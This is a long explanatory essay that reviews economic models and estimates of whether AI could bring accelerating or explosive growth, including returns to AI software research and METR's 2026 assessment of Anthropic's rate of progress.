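Something with a short description can still be hard to understand. *From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes the length of the shortest program that produces an output from the work needed to run that program, which can be enormous even when the program is very short. The genome's size limits the program's length but not the work needed to run it.

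Allen and Greaves were right that understanding the brain would be slow, but wrong that AI had to wait for it. *From Grind to Grasp* recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours and obtained a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. Developers built those agents without a theory of the brain. The brake that Allen and Greaves described applies to AI research that depends on understanding the brain, and an estimate of β for that research does not apply to a different approach.

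### Chollet's model of linear science

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), AI researcher François Chollet argues that science advances only linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, but physics did not advance more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. Computers became a million times faster after 1960, while the stock of good algorithms became only a few times better.

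Chollet simulates a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers take turns, each with 100 points of effort, and pick the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially with each successive researcher, so exponentially growing effort yields only linear progress.

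His numbers do not fit that conclusion. An exponential decline that starts with 801 and 310 would continue with 120, not 246. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is close to 801 times the square roots of 1, 2 and 3. The square root follows from the way he sets up the problem, and it holds roughly for the first 16 researchers, who account for about two-thirds of the total impact. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies cumulative impact by about 1.4, so r is about 0.5. Under that rule, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the growth rate, until the field runs out of discoveries.

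Chollet applies his exponential decline to an AI that improves itself and finds that its progress fades towards zero. Its progress would slow down with an r of 0.5, so a milder form of this argument holds. He allows for new fields, but assumes that they too become exponentially harder to find. He had no data for the model, which he describes as something from "a random blog".

The historical claim is also hard to test, since there is no unit for measuring progress in physics. Chollet later added a link to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists saw little or no rise in importance over a century in which science grew enormously. Their judgments are better evidence than one person's impression, but the number of prizes per year is fixed, so the comparison leaves out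 every discovery that did not win one.

### A century in a decade

If r is about 0.3, human researchers can't keep growth steady for long. Their number would have to keep growing at its past rate of 4.3% a year, from roughly ten million worldwide today to a billion in about 110 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) accept these low returns and still expect AI to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

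Their argument depends on how much research effort grows. They estimate that AI systems' capacity for research is growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run them at a given level of ability falls about tenfold and the computing power available grows about 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI does as much research as people do, so research effort rises ten-million-fold over the following decade. They put this into the idea production function with λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and a normal rate of progress of 1.25% a year. They report that technology improves about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the normal rate, and that a century of progress in a decade needs only about a 600-fold rise in effort.

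Solving the equation with their stated values gives somewhat different numbers. Technology improves 33-fold, equal to 280 years of progress, and achieving a century of progress in a decade takes about a 2,700-fold rise in research effort. Their 50-fold figure matches λ = 1 and β = 3.1 instead. Their conclusion still holds, since a ten-million-fold rise is far more than 2,700-fold. The table gives results for other increases, assuming effort grows smoothly over the decade.

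| Rise in research effort over ten years | Growth in effort per year | Years of normal progress achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (the historical trend) | 1.04-fold | 10 |
| 10-fold | 1.3-fold | 20 |
| 100-fold | 1.6-fold | 43 |
| 1,000-fold | 2-fold | 81 |
| 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | 100 |
| 10-million-fold | 5-fold | 280 |
| 100-trillion-fold (their aggressive scenario) | 25-fold | 660 |

Diminishing returns are severe here, but enough extra effort overwhelms them. Bloom and colleagues' findings therefore don't refute a technology explosion driven by a huge rise in outside effort, though they do count against the idea that technology in general would keep accelerating without such a rise.

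The weak point is the assumption that ten million times as much thinking amounts to ten million times as much research. Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time for experiments to run. If these needs limit the useful increase to tenfold, the decade brings 20 years of progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design far better experiments and replace many others with simulation. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from half a century of laboratory results, and few other fields have such a collection. They also argue that fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress elsewhere, because the average is what matters. However, their β comes from TFP, and a field that advances quickly raises TFP only in proportion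 to its share of the economy.

In a footnote, they test a less favorable equation suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort because researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel and must do the rest in sequence. With ten million times the effort, technology grows by 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal rate, and they concede that their case is then no longer clear. Their case is weaker than they suggest, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade, and the ten years together bring about 70 years' worth of progress. If ideas also get harder to find, with β at 2.4, the total is about 35 years.

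All of these figures also assume that ideas turn into productivity as readily as they did in the past. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* considers what Fort and colleagues' results would mean for AI. If Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, and AI can supply them. If the obstacle is instead putting inventions to use, AI could produce centuries' worth of ideas and leave much of the economy about as productive as before.

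## Growth of the whole economy

Computers have improved faster than almost any other technology, but US economic growth has not sped up with them. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). That period covers all of Kurzweil's data on computing, from the machines that counted the 1890 census to today's AI chips. At 2% a year, income doubles every 35 years, so Americans are about 20 times as rich as they were in the 1870s.

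The economy kept growing at 2% while computing power became 100 million times cheaper in the half century after 1970. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that someone who had known in 1970 how far the price would fall might well have expected most workers to become obsolete.

Growth at a steady percentage rate is ordinary exponential growth, so the US record of steady 2% growth is evidence against double exponential or hyperbolic growth in the economy as a whole, regardless of what happened in computing. Even that steady rate depended on a research effort that rose more than 20-fold after the 1930s.

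Kurzweil expected growth to speed up, but according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, it followed its old trend. Since 2001, US output has grown by more than 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In 2024, Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle": if technology were starting to destroy more jobs than it created, output per hour should have been rising fast.

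Free digital services such as search engines and video are probably not valuable enough to hide an acceleration in growth, although their omission from the statistics is a common explanation for why none appears. To hide an acceleration, the statistics would have to miss more value every year. If true growth had risen from 2% to 4% twenty years ago, Americans would now be almost 50% richer than the figures show.

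### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a break in this trend. He defines a singularity as a sharp and continuing rise in economic growth, driven by information technology. Whether it happens depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between information and other inputs, which measures how readily firms switch to an input when it gets cheaper. The dividing line is 1, as with Quiggin's elasticity of demand. The cheaper input takes up a growing share of spending if the elasticity is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1.

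In one simulation that Robin Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Capital's share of income gradually rises and economic growth accelerates. Growth can therefore accelerate while the rate of innovation stays constant, provided machines can replace people easily enough.

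Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with US data. The table is based on the summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| If a singularity were near | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth would speed up | It was slowing | Failed |
| Capital's share of income would approach 100% | It was rising slowly | Passed |
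| Capital goods would become very cheap | Outside computing, prices fell slowly | Failed |
| Capital would grow faster than output | It was falling slightly relative to output | Failed |
| Information technology would come to dominate the capital stock | Its share was rising slowly | Passed |
| Wage growth would speed up | It was slowing | Failed |

Two of the six tests passed, and both trends were so slow that Nordhaus did not expect a singularity before 2100. His results are good evidence that computers were not already causing explosive economic growth, but weaker evidence about AI, because they extend trends from decades when computers could do little of people's mental work.

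### Why one weak link holds back the rest

Economists usually explain the missing acceleration with weak links, which are tasks that limit total output because nothing can replace them. The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

Suppose that a house takes one day of design work and one day of building work, and that neither can replace the other. A hundred workers, half of them designers, finish 50 houses a day. Software then cuts the design work per house to a thousandth of a day, and nearly all the designers become builders. The workers now finish 99.9 houses a day, nearly double the earlier output, but another thousandfold improvement in design would add only a tenth of a house a day. If the first improvement took 20 years, it would raise annual growth by about 3.5 percentage points during that time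 and by almost nothing afterwards.

Real economies are less rigid than this, since people can partly replace expensive things with cheap ones. The next table shows how much difference this makes when two tasks each start with half of all spending, one gets cheaper, and workers move freely between them.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after one task gets 1,000 times cheaper | Output after it gets a million times cheaper | Share of spending on that task after the first thousandfold fall |
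|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the houses) | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 2.7-fold | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.8-fold | 4.0-fold | 3% |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 50% |
| 1.25 (Nordhaus's simulation) | 120-fold | 71,000-fold | 85% |

Below an elasticity of 1, output has a ceiling however cheap the improving task becomes. At 1 or above, it has none.

The last column suggests a way to find out whether the elasticity for computing is above or below 1. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US business income that went to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, then fell to 3.0%. Computers became widespread, but their price fell faster than their use grew. This points to an elasticity below 1, whereas Quiggin's 2005 estimate for computing was slightly above 1. The question is still open because the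 huge recent spending on AI chips could push the share up again.

### When automation does produce an explosion

Weak links restrain growth only while they exist. Aghion and colleagues start from a simple model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which capital takes over one task after another from workers. With g as the growth rate of technology and α as the importance of the automated tasks,

growth of income per person = g/(1 − α)

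If technology improves by 1.3% a year, income grows by about 2% when α is a third, by 2.6% when it is a half, and by 13% when it is nine-tenths. Automation raises growth because firms can keep adding machines but not workers. Yet two centuries of automation did not produce this steady rise in growth.

Zeira's model assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. Aghion and colleagues assume a lower one, so automated tasks take up a smaller share of total spending as they get cheaper. New automation raises capital's share of income while better machines lower it, and the two effects can balance. Growth can then stay steady even when machines do nearly all tasks.

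The balance no longer holds if machines do all the work. Suppose a year's output equals 40% of the stock of machines, firms invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by 3% a year. If machines also become twice as productive every decade, which is about 7% a year, total output grows by 10% a year at first, 18% after ten years, 34% after twenty and 66% after thirty. Apart from the wear on machines, this is the version of Kurzweil's equation that includes spending, with machines in place of knowledge, and it gives the same double exponential.

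If machines also do all the research, growing output funds more research and technology advances faster. In the idea production function, output then reaches infinity at a finite date for any constant β. Even the low returns that Bloom and colleagues measured for the US economy would not prevent this, because the number of machines grows ever faster and outweighs them. Full automation of both production and research is the clearest condition for explosive growth, but such growth also requires that land, energy and minerals do not become the next weak links.

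### A model fitted to past automation

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti tried to estimate how long this would take. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued their paper in November 2026, but the figures here come from a March draft, which carried a warning that its numbers might change.

Jones and Tonetti first work out how much automation contributed to US growth between 1950 and 2023. They divide the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

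TFP growth = contribution of people and other causes + capital's share of income × machines' lead over people

Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Multiplying this by capital's average share of 35% gives a contribution to growth of almost 1.3% a year. People and other causes contributed −0.1%, leaving the observed growth of about 1.2% a year. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of this growth would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

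This calculation depends on how many tasks machines performed in each decade, which no statistical office records. Jones and Tonetti asked an OpenAI research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. By these estimates, 33% of private business tasks were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If firms actually automated tasks at half the estimated rate, machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points instead of 3.6. The history is therefore much less certain than a figure like 87% suggests.

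To model the future, they add an idea production function in which machines also take over research tasks. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 and use returns to research of one third, which is close to the estimate of Bloom and colleagues. They then run the model at two speeds.

If automation continues at its historical pace in US business, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. This acceleration makes people 13% richer by 2060 than they would otherwise have been. Growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether machines will eventually be able to do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. After that, growth explodes in the first case and eventually drops to about 0.5% a year in the second.

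In the other run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A later version may be faster, since Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives growth of 13% in 2040.

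An approximate formula in the paper explains why the two runs differ so much:

strength of feedback = (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if 1.43 times this rate, plus the 0.5% a year by which people improve at their own tasks, exceeds the 3% growth of total output. The factor of 1.43 reflects the elasticity of 0.3. The threshold is therefore an automation rate of about 1.75%. US business has averaged 1.7%, and the run based on computers uses 4%. Because the US average is so close to the threshold, a small error in the estimated history could change the model's result from eventual steady growth to an eventual, though slow, explosion.

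Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks overnight. Infinitely productive software would raise US output by no more than 2%, because software accounts for about 2% of it. Infinitely productive cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by less than 20%, or by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5.

These estimates of the one-time gains are probably too low. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly 50% instead of under 20%. This would raise the ceiling on output but not remove it.

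### The dispute over the next fifteen years

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30% (Shenk, 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). This range reflects more than disagreement about how capable AI will be.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they call growth above 10% within 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They advise considering income levels before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

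Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce a growth explosion. They object that it needs five assumptions to hold together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, rather than on personal services, scarce physical goods or work too messy to automate.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
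- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second assumption restates the weak-link argument from the consumer's side. The fifth may be stricter than necessary, since growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even with steady innovation. But that simulation requires an elasticity above 1, which the falling income share of computers does not support.

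Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US output per person rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession alone would not be enough. William MacAskill, who argued that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20%.

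Anthropic's research institute published a scenario that reaches 15% even sooner. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* to show what different assumptions imply, and assign them no probabilities.

| Scenario | US output in 2030 compared with no AI | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth |
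| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Employment in cognitive occupations falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and growth reaches 15% a year |

In the extreme scenario, labor's share of income also falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median answers in a survey of 10,980 US adults came close to the substantial scenario.

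Even the 15% growth comes from AI taking over a large block of work within a few years, not from accelerating returns in Kurzweil's sense. Faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1% in all three scenarios, because research still depends on physical tasks. Jones and Tonetti's formula, with the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, gives a 1.5-fold rise in output from automating all cognitive work, or 2.25-fold if the rest of the economy also expands by half as workers move into it. Growth 13 points above normal would use up those gains in roughly three to seven years. Growth could continue at that rate only with robots that do physical work or with much faster research, and the scenarios include neither.

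Others expect far stronger feedback from research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. The model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years, and weak links do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

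Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes a model in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. In that model, growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of those tasks. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume, and mainly for that reason expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

Economists and AI optimists differ most on how soon machines will take over the tasks that would otherwise hold everything else back, especially physical work and the experimental parts of research. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap to these weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. But several of the models that produce very fast growth also include weak links, and Jones is an author of both the paper with 2.5% growth in 2075 and the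 one with 15% in 2030.

| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Assumed automation |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical speed | 2.5% in 2075 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4% to 5% over 10 to 15 years | Rapid AI progress, with slower effects on the economy |
| Jones and Tonetti, speed of computers | Almost 10% in 2040 | 4% of remaining human tasks a year |
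| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 15% in 2030 | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Above 20% | 30% of all tasks |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite within six years | All software research and 5% of other sectors |

To do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, AI would have to take over about 15% of the remaining cognitive tasks every year. The fastest rate that Jones and Tonetti found in any industry was 4.2%, in computers. These past rates support the slower forecasts. But earlier machines could do only the tasks they were designed for, while a general AI system can take on many kinds of office work at once. It is harder to know whether firms will hand that work over just as quickly.

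Jones's position lies between the two camps. He expects weak links to slow the effects of AI for years without preventing them, and thinks growth could eventually exceed 5% a year if AI removes nearly all the weak links. According to a Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), he finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job and has been a paid employee there since 30 June 2026.

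### What the current figures can show

US output grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). An earlier estimate was 1.5%, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

Total output also includes investment in AI itself. A data center counts as output when it is built, whether or not its AI ever makes anyone more productive. Output per hour is a better guide, and it has grown by about 2% a year on average since the 1940s. In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (Wolfers, 2026), published in late November, the economist Justin Wolfers wrote that AI's productivity boom had not yet arrived.

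The measured contribution of AI is also small so far. In a report covered by Fortune (2026), Bank of America's economists put it at 0.1%, compared with global growth of 3.5%, though they expect the eventual boost to be ten times larger than what is visible now.

These figures are evidence against the path in which machines throughout the economy are already improving as fast as they do in the computer industry. On that path, Jones and Tonetti's model has income per person growing by more than 4% a year by now. But the figures are not enough to distinguish between the remaining forecasts, which differ little before the late 2020s. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the divergence comes after 2027.

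Ordinary fluctuations would also hide a modest effect for a long time. Suppose productivity growth typically differs from its average by 1.5 percentage points in a given year. An extra half a point a year, the most that AI adds in the modest scenario, would then take about 36 years to stand out clearly, while an extra ten points would be obvious within a year. There have also been false alarms. US productivity growth rose to almost 3% a year in the decade after 1995, as firms adopted the Internet, and then fell back.

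Income shares may give an earlier signal. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. The share is moving in the direction that Nordhaus's capital-share test requires, but at that rate it would take about 150 more years to reach 100%.

Growth that stayed near 2% until 2030 would rule out the extreme scenario but not Jones and Tonetti's later explosion, because the economy in their model looks ordinary for decades before it.

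## Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

A feedback loop in AI research would show up in economic growth only after other industries had changed how they work. AI companies offer a more direct test, because their products already do part of the research that improves them. In the equations, when a technology supplies its own research effort, its progress accelerates without outside help if the returns to research, r, exceed 1. Economists have estimated r from past progress in AI software, and in 2026 outside evaluators measured how much faster one leading company was advancing.

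### Returns to AI software research

Eth and Davidson asked what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. No such systems existed in 2025, so they used the record of human researchers. If software efficiency has doubled r times for each doubling of human research, they reasoned, it should respond in the same way to research by AI. The simplest estimate divides one growth rate by another:

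r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

A program is twice as efficient if it reaches the same performance with half the computing power. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues compared this with the number of people publishing in the field and found an r of 1.4.

The table also includes later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these with Tadepalli's own estimates.

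| Field | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | | Erdil and colleagues |
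| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | | Eth and Davidson |

The last figure is the roughest. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted these numbers by judgment. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training might double r, and so might new abilities that efficiency figures miss. That gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computers for experiments each year, and researchers in their scenario would not. They put the chance of accelerating progress in that scenario at 30% to 60%. Each adjustment is large enough to move an estimate across the threshold, so the result depends as much on judgment as on data.

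Progress could be very fast for a while whether r is above or below the threshold. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite progress in under three months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to lower r before then, but they do not know how far away those limits are.

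### Efficiency and capability

Using a single r means treating many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

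If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and total AI labor does not grow. Accelerating progress therefore requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

The efficiency estimate is also a ratio of growth rates. Tadepalli combines four studies to estimate that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, and he estimates that research staff at leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives returns of 1.07.

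The capability estimate starts from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He calculates from the spread of task lengths that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, the returns come to 3.45.

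To see how uncertain these figures are, he ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

| | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49% depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The intervals are too wide to show which side of the threshold AI software is on. If a technology supplied all its own research, each doubling would take 2.3 times as long as the one before with returns of 0.45, and a third less time with returns of 2.52.

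Even the lower ends of the intervals are above 0.32, the estimate for the US economy as a whole, so returns in AI software are probably higher than in technology generally. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations, so it looks more likely to be the obstacle.

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than all the other inputs together. The four studies of this rate disagree widely. Used alone, the study that tracks the cost of running models would give returns of about 1.4, while the one with the lowest estimate would give 0.1.

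The capability estimate may be less reliable than it looks, because the 60% figure depends on 15 tasks that took people between four and 19 hours, while research projects can last months. When Tadepalli includes tasks of one to four hours, the figure drops to 30%. That change alone would leave capability returns at about 1.4. If research tasks also could not substitute for one another, returns would fall to about 0.5.

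### Computers for experiments

Tadepalli counts only the computers that run AI researchers. Those researchers would also need computers to test their ideas, and a fixed supply could limit their progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labor can replace computing power.

They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per researcher, the two inputs are good substitutes, but if that amount hardly changes, companies need both.

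The first version of the model counts all the computing power used for research and finds an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace computing power. The second version counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Each experiment takes more computing power as those models grow. This version finds an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

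Whether a software intelligence explosion is plausible depends on this difference. If computers and labor start out equally important, even unlimited AI labor would at most double the effective research input with an elasticity of 0.5, and would add only 8% with an elasticity of 0.1. In either case, progress could accelerate only if each discovery made further percentage gains easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

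The data can't show which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong.

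Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If an improved algorithm could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test ideas on models near the frontier, better software doesn't increase the number of tests, because companies also use it to make their frontier models more powerful.

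Small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If researchers can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful ones, but they get that gain only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain speeds up research without changing the conditions for an intelligence explosion, unless AI keeps getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to keep improving at this. They also expect them to catch design mistakes before an experiment starts and to stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

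### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithms are hardly worth using in a small training run but very valuable in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. Using invented numbers, he supposes that it multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

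If researchers discover such a method and their company then buys far more computers, the measured gain in efficiency is partly due to the computers. With a fixed stock of computers, that part of the gain would disappear, so estimates of r from past data are too high.

Davidson thinks the error is small because he expects companies to compare each new model with a recent one. In another invented example, which shows how to correct for the error, a company trains a model in 2025, then uses three times as much computing power and better algorithms in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed ten times the original computing power to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3-fold (ten divided by three). If the company instead trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and the 2025 amount of computing power, the 2025 algorithms would need only 2.5 times that amount to match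 it, so the true gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

The corrected gain is 24% smaller when counted in doublings, which makes r 24% smaller too. This change is small compared with Tadepalli's interval, but it would lower his central estimate of r for efficiency from 1.07 to about 0.8.

Studies that cover longer periods have a bigger problem. The lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates, which would put efficiency returns at 0.1, comes from a study of a gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. The study found that only 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The estimate is probably too low for predicting an explosion, because a method discovered on today's large computers would immediately bring its full benefit at that scale. But researchers could run out of such methods sooner without larger computers to make new ones worthwhile.

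### Time to train each generation

Companies often spend months training a frontier model, and a model that is better at AI research can't start work until its training ends. This training time is the generation time in Ord's argument, and it has to shrink rapidly towards zero for growth to reach infinity at a finite date.

Eth and Davidson show how training time might shrink. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 25% less, they all fit into eight months. Shortening runs uses up some of a company's efficiency gains. For example, a company with a 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model.

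Companies can also improve a model without training it from scratch, through fine-tuning or better tools. A simulation by Davidson suggests that the need for training would make the path from full automation to strongly superhuman AI up to three times longer. That would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as training runs have no minimum length.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has tried several ways of measuring how much AI already speeds up technical work. Its experiments with software developers compared tasks done with and without AI, but by February 2026 it considered the results unreliable (METR, 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also could not accurately report how long each task took.

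In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI affected the speed and value of their own work. The typical participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR expected the reported speedup to overstate the gain in value and saw reasons to doubt the size of both estimates.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

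The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

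Anthropic's internal models strengthen the case for a faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models do not fit that pattern.

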